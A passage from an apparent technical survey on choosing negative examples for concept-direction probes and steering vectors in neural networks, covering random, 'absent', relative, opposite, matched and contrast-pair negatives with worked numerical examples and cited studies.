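$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \left[p\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} + (1-p)\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_{0}\right] = (1-p)(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{0})$$

Random negatives that contain the concept shorten the direction without turning it, if the analyst's positives are typical of all inputs with the concept. They also lower the probe's measured accuracy. If 40% of random inputs have the concept and the positive and negative sets are the same size, a perfect detector of the concept would score only 80%.

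The most obvious argument for random negatives is that they are easy to collect. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden has about 50 labelled examples, whereas anyone can draw random images from a large unlabelled collection. Random negatives also don't favour any particular foil, which is an alternative that a concept might be compared with. An analyst who measures stripes against dots has to defend the choice of dots. If she measures stripes, dots and meshes against the same random images, she doesn't have to choose a foil for each one, and she can compare the results.

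A random set of negatives does not control for other ways the positives differ from it. If the striped pictures are close-ups of fabric and the random ones are ordinary photographs, the direction will also include whatever the network computes for close-ups. Matching the negatives to the positives deals with this but takes much more work.

### Testing against many random sets

Random negatives also make a significance test possible, because the analyst can always draw another set. The analyst needs this test because the procedure returns a vector for any two folders of pictures, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore fit each direction many times, typically 500, with the same positives and a new batch of random negatives each time. Each run gives a TCAV score, and a t-test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value for a direction with no consistent effect. They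 also use a stricter threshold to correct for testing multiple hypotheses.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use a somewhat more careful version. They fit 30 directions for the concept and a set of "random CAVs", which separate one random set from another. They then test whether the two groups have the same average TCAV score and call the concept meaningful if *p* is below 0.01. This avoids assuming that meaningless directions have an average score of exactly 0.5, although they found that it was often very close.

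A statistically significant effect can be small. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5 over 500 runs, but only about one over 30 runs. An analyst can make almost any small, consistent deviation significant by running the fit more times, so the average score matters more than the *p*-value.

A more serious limitation is that the positives stay the same in every run. If the "striped" folder consists of zebras on grass, grass is part of the direction all 500 times, and the test will still find a consistent effect. The test can rule out a chance result of the random sample, but it can't detect a problem with the positives.

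### How much the direction varies

TCAV scores can differ a lot between runs, even with the same network and concept. Wenkmann and Garreau describe an analyst who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so can't tell whether the concept matters. They showed mathematically that the variance of the direction, summed over all its components, falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance, so the typical error shrinks by a factor of about three.

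They confirmed this rate in experiments with images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. For each value of *N* between 10 and 300, they fitted 50 directions on different random samples, and repeated the procedure ten times. The rate was about the same for logistic regression, support vector machines and the difference of means.

Their analysis holds the positives fixed, so it covers only part of the uncertainty. For a difference of means with *n* positives and *N* negatives, the total sampling variance is

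$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{+})}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{-})}{N}$$

where each trace measures how widely a set's activations spread around their average. With 50 positives and 50 negatives of similar spread, each set contributes half of the variance. Raising the negatives to 5,000 removes nearly all of their half and leaves the other half untouched. An analyst with only 50 positives therefore gains little beyond a few hundred negatives.

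In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of TCAV scores stopped falling at moderate values of *N*, even though the direction kept getting more stable. They attribute this to pictures whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and a tiny change in the direction can flip the sign for such a picture. Averaging over *s* independent runs helps, because the variance of the average falls as 1/*s*.

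The best way to use a fixed supply of random pictures therefore depends on the purpose. An analyst who has 2,000 of them and wants a stable direction for steering should use them all in a single fit. If she wants a stable TCAV score, she should split them, say into 40 runs of 50, and average the scores.

### "Absent" labels and the melanoma experiment

Labels that mark a concept as absent let the analyst remove examples that contain the concept from the negative set. This seems especially sensible in medicine, where inputs look alike and a random one may well show the sign being studied. However, it created a new problem when Nicolson and colleagues tried it on skin cancer.

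They further trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, to recognise melanoma in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesion images. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 on held-out images. They then fitted directions for 12 clinical concepts from Derm7pt, the dataset with expert labels for the seven-point checklist. They also hand-labelled three features that might mislead the network: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. Each concept had 70 images, and they used 30 random seeds for the negative set, giving 30 directions per concept.

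With random negatives, the probes for the clinical concepts were 50–65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Derm7pt labels each sign as regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical) or absent, so the researchers switched to using the "absent" images as negatives. Accuracy rose to 60–75%. Probes for the corners, borders and rulers reached 80–90%, which the researchers attributed to these concepts being simpler.

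The TCAV scores also looked convincing. They agreed across layers for many of the clinical concepts, and irregular signs scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. A researcher could have reported from these results alone that the network uses these concepts much as a doctor does.

The problem appeared when Nicolson and colleagues measured the cosines between the directions. With "absent" negatives, the direction for regular vascular structures had a cosine of zero or below with every concept except irregular vascular structures (0.11). These two concepts are opposed descriptions of the blood vessels visible in a lesion, so their directions should be among the least similar. Other opposed concepts were also often each other's nearest neighbours. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

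The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical directions could support meaningful TCAV scores. The directions fitted against random negatives had poor accuracy, and those fitted against "absent" images didn't seem to represent the concepts they were named after. Switching negatives had barely changed the TCAV scores, so plausible scores were no evidence that the directions were right.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the opposed directions resembled each other because they shared a negative set. They didn't test this separately, and 0.11 is a small cosine, but the explanation makes sense. "Regular against absent" and "irregular against absent" both compare lesions that have visible vessels with lesions that don't, so both directions should partly represent the presence of vessels.

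### The shared-negative effect

Two directions with a common negative set can look related even if their positives have nothing in common. Suppose the average activations of three groups are orthogonal and of equal length:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_A = (1,0,0), \quad \boldsymbol{\mu}_B = (0,1,0), \quad \boldsymbol{\mu}_N = (0,0,1)$$

Using the third group as negatives for both of the others gives the directions (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 1, which comes entirely from the negatives, and each has length √2. The cosine is therefore

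$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

The three averages are the corners of an equilateral triangle. Both directions start from the negative corner and run along sides of the triangle, so the angle between them is 60°, whose cosine is 0.5. If the negatives' average is *r* times as long as the other two, the cosine becomes *r*²/(1 + *r*²), which is 0.8 when *r* is 2.

If the negatives are instead a random mixture with equal shares of all three groups, their average lies at the centre of the triangle. The directions from there to corners A and B are 120° apart, so their cosine is −0.5. Changing only the negatives has made the same two sets of positives look clearly opposed instead of clearly related.

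This fits the melanoma results quite well, with "regular", "irregular" and "absent" as the three groups. The concepts also shared the same random negatives, but these lay among the groups instead of at one corner. Real lesions don't divide into equal thirds, and the group averages won't be equally far apart, so the values of 0.5 and −0.5 are only an illustration.

The cosine between two concept directions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the negatives. Using different "absent" images for each direction would not remove the effect, because the two samples would have nearly the same average. Refitting both directions against random inputs shows whether their similarity depends on the baseline. An analyst who wants to know how regular vessels differ from irregular ones can compare the two directly.

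### Other concepts as negatives

Kim and colleagues call the direction from such a comparison a relative CAV. They introduced it because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to have similar directions when measured against random pictures. Using pictures of black hair as the negative set removes much of what the two concepts have in common. An input's projection onto this direction then measures whether it is closer to brown hair or to black. With more than two concepts, the analyst can pool the others into one negative set, for example by measuring stripes against dots and meshes together.

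The difference of means makes it clear what such a direction leaves out. If **μ**_R is the average of the random pictures, then

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{stripes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{dots}} = (\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{stripes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_R) - (\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{dots}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_R)$$

Sensitivities subtract in the same way. Suppose a picture's zebra score has a sensitivity of 3 to the stripes direction and 2 to the dots direction, before either is scaled to unit length. The relative sensitivity is 1 for stripes against dots and −1 for dots against stripes. The relative sensitivity for dots is therefore negative, even though adding dots would raise the zebra score. Across a whole class, the two relative TCAV scores add up to 1 if no sensitivity is exactly zero, so one concept's score can rise only if the other's falls.

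Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs for some of their best-known results, including stripes in zebras and the diagnostic signs of diabetic retinopathy. Their high score for stripes is evidence that stripes mattered more to the "zebra" class than the other textures did, but it doesn't establish how much stripes mattered overall.

Relative CAVs are a good choice when the analyst wants to distinguish between particular concepts, such as two signs that doctors tend to confuse. They are a poor way to detect a concept in arbitrary inputs, because even a photograph of a bare wall gets a score on the stripes–dots scale, although it has neither stripes nor dots.

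### Opposites

Using a concept's opposite, from the far end of the same scale, as the negative set gives a larger contrast, which can help isolate one property. Druc and colleagues tested this on computer-generated ellipsoids with a bump of varying height. When all the ellipsoids had the same proportions, a direction fitted on high bumps against random shapes was enough to control the bump's height. When the proportions also varied, they needed low bumps as the negatives. The resulting direction changed the bump without changing the rest of the shape.

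They attribute the difficulty to correlations between the numbers in the autoencoder's compressed layer. The size of the contrast probably mattered as well. If random shapes have bumps of medium height on average, comparing high bumps with low ones rather than with random shapes roughly doubles the difference in height. Chance differences in proportions between the two sets don't grow with it, so they make up less of the direction.

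Measuring happy text against sad text, its opposite, also cancels the topic of emotion, because both kinds of text are about emotion. Suppose one neuron responds to whether an emotion is pleasant and another to how emotional the text is. Happy text averages (3, 4) on these two neurons, sad text (−3, 4) and neutral text (0, 0).

The happy direction measured against sad text is (6, 0), so a text's score on it doesn't depend on how emotional the text is. Measured against neutral text, the direction is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) as a unit vector. A typical sad text scores 0.6 × (−3) + 0.8 × 4 = 1.4 on this direction, while a neutral text scores 0. A happiness detector fitted against neutral text would therefore rank a sad text, such as a letter about a funeral, as happier than a neutral one, such as a bus timetable.

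The first direction can't indicate whether a text expresses any emotion. It gives a timetable the same score as a text whose pleasant and unpleasant feelings balance out, because both lie in the middle of the scale. Subtracting this direction during steering would also push the model towards sadness, when the aim may only have been to make its answers less cheerful.

Using opposites as negative examples also assumes that the network represents the two concepts at opposite ends of one line. If a model represents happiness and sadness along separate directions, the difference of means combines them, and a text can score higher just by being less sad. An analyst can check for this by fitting a direction for each emotion against neutral text. If the two emotions share a line, these directions should point roughly opposite ways once the analyst has removed the part that represents emotion in general.

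### A generic baseline corpus

When the positives are a complete dataset with no labelled counterpart, the analyst may choose a second, more ordinary dataset as the baseline. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) took positives from PubMedQA, a dataset of biomedical questions and answers, and negatives from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. They sampled 8,192 prompt-response pairs from each dataset, used 80% for training, and averaged the activations over the response tokens.

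Subtracting the Alpaca examples was meant to cancel generic assistant behaviour and leave what is specific to the biomedical domain. This is a reasonable choice for a broad domain, and random web text would not have cancelled that behaviour. But PubMedQA contains research questions, while Alpaca's instructions cover many kinds of tasks, so the direction may also represent the form of the question or an academic style. It is safer to describe the direction as "PubMedQA compared with Alpaca" than as "biomedicine".

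### Word vectors in introspection studies

Studies of introspection in language models use a set of words as the baseline. To test whether a model can report on its own internal state, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a word's vector to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

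To get the vector for "dust", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded the activation just before its answer. The baseline was the average activation for the same prompt with 100 other words, such as desks, gondolas and honey. Subtracting this baseline from the "dust" activation removes what the prompts have in common, including the request itself.

Reversing such a vector doesn't give the opposite of dust, because the average of 100 assorted words is not a concept. Lindsey notes that the reversed vectors have no obvious meaning. When injected at a suitable strength, they still led the model to report a thought about as often as the original vectors did, but the words it named followed no visible pattern. A reversed happy–sad direction, by comparison, has an obvious meaning.

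Since all the words share one baseline, the shared-negative effect could in principle make their vectors look alike. Averaging over many words nearly eliminates it. If the activations for different words scatter independently around a common centre, two words measured against the same *n* baseline words have an expected cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The formula gives a cosine of 0.5 for a single baseline word and 0.01 for 100. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the cosines between vectors for 500 words in Google's Gemma3-27B, measured against a baseline of 100 common nouns. They averaged 0.032, close to the formula's value, with a standard deviation of 0.281. That spread is far too wide for unrelated vectors in 5,376 dimensions, so many pairs of words must have clearly similar or clearly opposed vectors, presumably in part because their meanings are related.

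Adding more words can't correct a baseline that is skewed towards one kind of word. Lindsey's list includes justice and courage, but most of its entries are physical things. A vector for "betrayal" measured against this list would include part of the general difference between abstract nouns and objects, as well as betrayal itself. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, and if Lindsey measured those against the same list, the baseline may have contributed to that result. Repeating the experiment with 100 abstract nouns as the baseline would show whether the advantage remains.

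## Matched negatives and contrast pairs

When most of the striped pictures show zebras on grass and the negatives are random, the "striped" direction also partly represents grass. Using only empty lawns as negatives overcorrects, so that grass lowers a picture's score for stripes. The analyst needs negatives that show grass exactly as often as the positives do, which statisticians call matching. A matched negative, whether found or made, resembles the positives in everything except the concept.

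Matching comes from studies in which researchers can't assign people to groups at random. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked hospital patients with lung cancer how much they smoked. For each cancer patient, they also interviewed a patient of the same sex and five-year age group who didn't have lung cancer. Age and sex affect both smoking habits and the risk of cancer, so without matching, a difference in smoking could have come from a difference in age. The controls had to resemble the cancer patients, but not the general population. Similarly, matched negatives for "striped" may look nothing like typical photographs.

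### What an imbalance adds to the direction

Suppose that each attribute of an input adds its own fixed vector to the activation:

$$\mathbf{a}(x) = \mathbf{a}_0 + c(x)\,\mathbf{u} + \sum_j z_j(x)\,\mathbf{w}_j + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(x)$$

Here *c*(*x*) is 1 if the input has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and **u** is the concept's effect on the activation. Each *z*ⱼ(*x*) is the amount of some other attribute, such as grass or sentence length, and **w**ⱼ is that attribute's effect per unit. The last term is noise. Averaging over each set and subtracting removes the constant **a**₀, and in large sets the noise averages out. What remains is

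$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{-} = \mathbf{u} + \sum_j \left(\bar{z}_j^{\,+} - \bar{z}_j^{\,-}\right)\mathbf{w}_j$$

The difference of means is the concept's effect plus the effect of every other attribute multiplied by that attribute's imbalance between the sets. An attribute contributes nothing if the sets are balanced on it, however common it is, or if the layer doesn't respond to it.

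Take stripes with an effect of (1, 0) and grass with an effect of (0, 2), and suppose 90% of the positives show grass. The direction then depends on how many of the negatives show it:

| Negatives with grass | Direction | Cosine with the effect of stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (1, 1.6) | 0.53 |
| 50% | (1, 0.8) | 0.78 |
| 70% | (1, 0.4) | 0.93 |
| 90% | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 100% | (1, −0.2) | 0.98 |

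With the direction in the top row, a picture of an empty lawn scores 3.2 points above a picture with neither attribute, while a picture of a striped shirt indoors scores only 1 point above. Rough matching helps a lot, since an imbalance of 20 percentage points still gives a cosine of 0.93.

Small imbalances add up, though. Suppose 25 attributes each have an effect as long as that of grass, in directions orthogonal to each other and to that of stripes, and each is imbalanced by 10 percentage points. Each adds a vector of length 0.2. Their sum has length 1, the same as the effect of stripes, so the cosine falls to 0.71.

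Chance also produces imbalances. If half of all pictures show grass and each set has 30 pictures, the share with grass typically differs between the two sets by about 13 percentage points, which lowers the cosine to 0.97 in this example. With 10 pictures in each set, the typical difference is 22 points and the cosine is 0.91.

### Where the formula stops working

The sum includes every attribute that affects the activation, even those nobody has thought of. An analyst who balances grass, lighting and image size may still have positives from one photo agency and negatives from another. Doll and Hill had the same problem, because matching on age and sex does not correct for an unrecorded difference in occupation.

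The formula also assumes that effects add, so that stripes change the activation by the same amount on grass as indoors. If they don't, the model needs an interaction term, a vector **q** that appears only when an input has both attributes. With shares *p*₊ and *p*₋ of grass in the two sets, the difference of means becomes

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{-} = \mathbf{u} + (p_{+} - p_{-})\,\mathbf{w} + p_{+}\,\mathbf{q}$$

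Matching removes the middle term but leaves the last one. Let **q** be (0, 1), so that stripes have an effect of (1, 0) indoors and (1, 1) on grass. If 90% of each set shows grass, the direction is (1, 0.9), and its cosine with the indoor effect is only 0.74, even though the sets are balanced. If 10% of each set shows grass, the cosine is above 0.99.

The first of these directions correctly gives the average effect of stripes in a collection where nine pictures in ten show grass. But no single direction fits both the grass and the indoor pictures, however well the negatives are matched. An analyst can check for this problem by fitting one direction on the grass pictures and another on the indoor pictures, with matched negatives for each, and comparing the two.

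### From balanced sets to edited pairs

The loosest form of matching gives the positive and negative sets the same proportion of each attribute without pairing individual examples. Pfau and colleagues did this when they gave each of their colour sets the same number of images from every class. This takes little work if the collection already has labels for the attributes, but balancing each attribute separately doesn't guarantee that their combinations are balanced. For example, half the images in each set may show animals and half may be outdoors, while the positives show animals outdoors and people indoors and the negatives show animals indoors and people outdoors. This mismatch can distort the concept direction if the attributes interact in their effects on the network's activations, but not if their effects add.

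Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each positive with a similar negative, without requiring a list of attributes to match. Hiramatsu and colleagues used it to compare biomedical answers with general ones. For every token in the biomedical text, they found the token in the general text with the most similar activation, measured by cosine, and took the difference between the two activations. An activation reflects both the token and its context, so pairing similar tokens should cancel much of the token's contribution and leave the difference in context.

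One general token may be matched to several biomedical tokens. Averaged over all the pairs, the method is therefore a difference of means in which a negative matched to *k* positives counts *k* times. Suppose 90 of 100 positives have some attribute and only 10 of 100 negatives do. Good matching would use each of those 10 negatives about nine times, which balances the attribute but gives 10 examples 90% of the weight in the negative average. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the effective sample size of the 100 negatives is then about 12. Hiramatsu and colleagues limit this problem by searching for matches within small batches, so that a few negatives can't dominate the whole dataset.

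Another drawback of matching on activations is that, among otherwise similar negatives, it selects those closest to having the concept, because the activation also contains the concept. This should shorten the direction somewhat, though probably not by much when the token affects the activation far more than the concept does.

Hard negatives share the positives' subject but lack the concept. AxBench, the benchmark that Balasubramanian and Feizi used for their detection tests, includes hard negatives for each concept. For "references to JSON objects", these are texts with code that handles data structures but never mentions JSON. A detector that has only learned to recognise code will do well against random text and fail on these. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that their retrieval method beat a trained competitor by 0.10 AUROC on the hard negatives. But each concept had only two to eight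 hard negatives, compared with 36 random ones, so one misranked text can change a concept's result considerably.

The strictest form of matching is a contrast pair made by a minimal edit, in which someone takes a positive example and changes only the concept. This also holds unmeasured properties constant. If an artist paints the stripes out of a photograph of a shirt, the camera, the lighting and the photo agency stay the same, even if nobody recorded them.

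Linguists define such pairs strictly. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), a minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that expresses the same message with a single error. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" are not a minimal pair because the second sentence contains several errors. In the paper's toy language, which has three grammatical strings and five ungrammatical ones, only 7 of the 15 pairs with the same meaning are minimal. Concepts like sarcasm can't be counted the way grammatical errors can, so whether an edit changed only the sarcasm is partly a matter of judgement.

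Exact matching may also leave many examples without a partner. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) swaps activations between recordings that have the same speaker and words but a different emotion. In two collections of emotional speech, 866 of 1,014 clips (85%) had an eligible partner in CREMA-D, but only 474 of 1,000 did in VESUS. The clips with partners may differ systematically from those without, for instance if some speakers recorded more emotions than others.

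### When pairing changes the result

If every positive has one negative and all pairs count equally, shuffling the partners does not change the difference of means, as the equation in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* implies. Matching affects the result by determining which examples enter the negative set.

Some "contrastive pairs" are matched at random. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, sorted responses into a pool that showed a fault, such as toxicity, and a pool that didn't, then drew 128 pairs by randomly matching responses across the pools. These pairs give a usable difference of means, but the pairing doesn't control for other differences between the pools. For unfaithfulness, the faulty pool contained responses with at least one claim that the source text didn't support. A long response has more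 chances to include such a claim, so the faulty responses were probably longer on average, and random pairing would keep that difference.

Two of their four concepts came from a dataset that already had contrast pairs. The researchers split these pairs into independent pools and then sampled at random, so a question could end up in one sample without its counterpart in the other. The resulting chance imbalances should be small with 128 examples on each side, but they would matter much more with ten.

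Pairing changes the result when the groups are uneven. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) used a question-answering benchmark that lists one best answer and several incorrect answers to each question. For each question, they subtracted the average features of the incorrect answers from those of the best answer, then averaged these differences over all training questions.

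Suppose the data had just two questions, one about teeth with five incorrect answers and one about tax with a single incorrect answer. If a researcher pooled the answers, half of the positives but five-sixths of the negatives would be about teeth, an imbalance of 33 percentage points. Subtracting within each question before averaging across questions removes this imbalance. Kaneko and colleagues had no such pairs for sentiment and compared the averages of unrelated positive and negative sentences. They note that contrasts within the same input reduce confounding from content.

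The number of pairs also matters, because a single pair leaves every incidental difference between its two prompts in the vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two widely used methods for steering language models. Activation Addition subtracts the activations for a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages the differences over many pairs. If the incidental differences in a pair add up to a vector three times as long as the concept's effect and perpendicular to it, the steering vector from that pair has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the concept direction. If these differences are also unrelated from pair to pair, averaging over 100 pairs raises the similarity to 0.96. Averaging doesn't shrink a difference that recurs in all 100 pairs.

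### The topic-skew experiment

Few experiments deliberately create an imbalance to measure its effect. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, did so with ten concepts from AxBench. They clustered the activations of the benchmark's instructions to sort the instructions into five topics. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

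The researchers fitted steering directions on both and had a language model grade the steered answers from 0 to 2. The score combines how clearly the answer expresses the concept, how well it fits the instruction and how fluent it is. One of their methods, grand-mean centring, closely resembles the difference of means. It subtracts the mean of all the concepts' means from the target concept's mean.

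| Method | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed | Cosine with the topic direction, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-mean centring | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| The same, with the topic direction subtracted | – | 0.583 | 0 by construction |
| The researchers' own method | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew cut the score for grand-mean centring by 46%. In the researchers' main experiment, unsteered models scored about 0.16 on AxBench. If the baseline was similar for these ten concepts, the skew removed nearly two-thirds of the improvement from steering.

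The cosines fit the imbalance formula. If a vector has a cosine of 0.849 to the topic direction, its topic component is about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. This happens to be the same ratio as in (1, 1.6), the direction for stripes when 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives show grass. A direction named after a concept can therefore consist mostly of topic and still steer somewhat towards the concept.

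The other two methods remove topic after averaging, one using topic labels and the other using only how activations vary within each concept class. The labelled version scored 0.583 on the skewed data, slightly above the 0.565 that grand-mean centring reached on the natural mix. With ten concepts this difference may be chance, but it makes sense because the natural mix wasn't matched for topic either. Texts about dog training and texts about drug regulation naturally differ in topic.

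The experiment is small, and its design probably favoured a strong effect. The researchers defined the topics by clustering activations, so the topics were certain to be well separated in activation space. A skew in a subtler attribute, like politeness, might have a smaller effect. It is also unclear from the combined score whether the skewed directions produced answers that expressed the concept less or answers that drifted off the subject.

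### Counterfactuals written by people

One way to get matched text is to ask people to write it. *CEBaB* (2022) is a benchmark for estimating how much real-world concepts affect a language model's predictions. Crowdworkers rewrote short restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the service, while leaving the rest alone.

Restaurant reviews are a good test because opinions of the food and the service tend to go together. Suppose that 80% of reviews that praise the food also praise the service, compared with 30% of reviews that criticise the food. A "good food" direction fitted on unedited reviews then includes half of the effect of good service, because the two rates differ by 50 percentage points. If someone rewrites each review to reverse only its opinion of the food, the opinion of the service is the same in both versions, so this difference falls to zero.

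Comparing the model's predictions for a review before and after an edit also shows the edit's effect on that review, whereas a difference of means gives only an average effect. Researchers can then look for interactions, such as whether bad food lowers the predicted rating less when the service was already terrible.

Human editors make more varied changes than templates do, and the contexts also vary because each pair starts from a different real review. But paid editors have reason to change as little as they can, so some will swap "delicious" for "bland" and others will just insert "wasn't". Human editing is also expensive and only works for concepts that a person can change on request. Someone can rewrite a review so that the food is bad, but it is much less obvious how to alter a chess position so that only the king's safety changes.

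### What an edit leaves behind

Every edit changes the text as well as the concept, and if the same kind of edit recurs across pairs, it affects the direction like any other imbalance between the positives and negatives. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as things that often differ between positive and negative prompts, and treats constructing the contrast as a central problem of steering.

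Negation is the most common trace left by editing one example into its opposite. *SteerVLM* (2025), which steers models that combine images and text, includes the pair "I enjoy reading stories with intricate details" and "I don't enjoy reading stories with intricate details". The sentences differ only in the word "don't". If a whole set of pairs used this edit, the direction would contain the full effect of negation, and a sentence like "I don't mind detail" might score on the wrong side.

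The other pairs in the same set avoid negation but introduce other differences. "Volunteering feels fulfilling" and "Volunteering feels like an obligation" are fairly closely matched. Another pair contrasts gentle warmth and sunshine with the crisp air of a snowy landscape, and nearly every word differs. Both describe things a person might enjoy, so the contrast captures a preference for summer over winter rather than whether the speaker enjoys sunshine.

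In the usual design for CAA, both members of a multiple-choice pair contain the same question and the same two options, and differ only in the answer letter at the end, (A) or (B). If the behaviour under study were always option A, the direction would also contain the difference between the letters. To avoid this, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes assigning the letters at random, and doing the same with "Yes" and "No".

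Random assignment leaves a small imbalance. With 50 questions, the shares of A and B among the positives typically differ by about 14 percentage points. Assigning each order to exactly half of the questions removes this difference with no extra effort.

### A happy sentence and a formal email

Consider the pair "I am happy today because it is sunny" and "I am not happy today because it is raining". It looks like a clean contrast for happiness, and anyone reading it quickly would accept it. At least four things differ:

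- The speaker's mood, which is the intended concept.
- The weather, sunny against raining.
- Negation, since only the second sentence contains "not".
- The length, eight words against nine.

The word "happy" appears in both sentences, so it contributes little to the contrast by itself. If the analyst reads the activation at the last token, as is common, she compares the activations at "sunny" and "raining", so the weather probably also accounts for much of the difference. The negative sentence is slightly ambiguous too, because it can mean that the speaker is happy for some reason other than the rain.

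The obvious repair is to fix the weather and use an opposite instead of a negation: "I am happy today because it is raining" against "I am sad today because it is raining". This leaves only the two emotion words, but a direction fitted on such pairs may then respond to the words "happy" and "sad" wherever they occur. A fuller repair crosses the attributes:

| | Sunny | Raining |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | happy; not sad | happy; not sad |
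| Negatives | sad; not happy | sad; not happy |

Each set now has four sentences. The words "happy", "sad" and "not" appear equally often in both sets, and so do the two kinds of weather. If the network only added up the effects of separate words, the difference of means would be zero. Any remaining difference must come from how the words combine. The analyst wants to find this interaction because it is much closer to what one means by the speaker's mood. Few people are sad because it is sunny, but being happy about rain is about as strange, so the odd sentences are balanced too. "Not sad" is less cheerful than "happy", so the contrast will be weaker than in the original pair.

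The second pair is meant to capture formality. The positive is "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance", and the negative is "Text a friend about how the quarter went". In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give this pair as an example of the 50 template-based pairs they built for each of five traits.

Both prompts concern the same three months and are similar in length, at seven and eight words. Almost everything else differs. The positive is for an email and the negative is for a text message. The negative mentions a friend, while the positive only implies a workplace. "Summarizing" calls for an overview, but one can tell a friend about a single bad week. The prompts also differ in how formally they are worded, so the direction mixes the request for formal writing with the formality of the prompt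 itself.

Some of these differences are less clearly irrelevant to formality than the weather was. People write more formally in professional emails than in texts to friends, so a reader could argue that the medium and the recipient are part of formality. But informal emails and stiff text messages also exist, and a monitor built on this direction might flag every email as formal. An analyst who wants to isolate formality could ask for a formal and an informal email to the same colleague about the same quarter. She would also have to vary the instructions, because otherwise the words "formal" and "informal" would be another consistent difference between the two sets.

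The other example pairs are uneven in quality. The agreeableness pair keeps "a colleague's proposal" on both sides and changes only the response to it. The politeness pair also changes who is being answered, from a colleague in the positive to "someone" in the negative. Testing the model's output may not expose such flaws. In the smaller of their two models, Venkatesh and Kurapath used another method to fit a second formality vector to the same pairs. Its cosine similarity with the difference-of-means vector was only 0.14, yet the two vectors had nearly the same effect on the formality of the output.

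### Whether the pairs agree

Unlike two separate sets, matched pairs let the analyst compute the difference within each pair and check whether these differences point the same way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether this agreement predicts how well steering works. Braun used CAA on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

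Steering had been unreliable on these datasets. It worked on average for many behaviours, but it did little for some, and on individual questions it could push the model the wrong way. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose pair differences had higher cosine similarity with one another. It was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations were better separated along the direction. Both measures take little computation, so an analyst can use them before steering to identify directions that are unlikely to work.

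Agreement between pairs is weak evidence that the direction represents the intended behaviour, because any other difference the pairs share also increases agreement. Suppose the behaviour contributes (1, 0) to each pair's difference, and answering A rather than B contributes (0, 2). If option A always shows the behaviour, every pair gives (1, 2). The pairs agree perfectly, but their direction has a cosine of only 0.45 with the behaviour. If option A shows the behaviour in exactly half of the pairs, the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a cosine of −0.6 with each other. The average cosine between pairs drops to about 0.2, but the mean difference is (1, 0), which matches the behaviour's effect exactly.

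Pairs can agree poorly because a strong nuisance attribute was matched well. To interpret low agreement, the analyst should first group the pairs by the attributes she balanced, such as the letter, and measure agreement within each group. High agreement is convincing only if the pairs have little in common apart from the concept.

### Matching too much

Epidemiologists use the term over-matching for when researchers match groups on something that is part of, or results from, the thing they want to compare. If Doll and Hill had matched their patients on whether they carried a cigarette lighter, for example, most of the difference in smoking between the two groups would have disappeared.

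Suppose an analyst wants a direction for "informal", and 80% of her informal texts contain contractions, compared with 10% of her formal ones. Let contractions have an effect of (0, 1) and the rest of informality an effect of (1, 0). The direction is (1, 0.7) without matching and (1, 0) if she matches on contractions. If contractions only tend to accompany informality, matching has removed a confound. If they are part of being informal, matching has made the direction worse, since it now has a cosine of 0.82 with the one she wanted, (1, 0.7). She can't tell from the formula which case applies, so she has to decide what the concept includes before she builds the sets.

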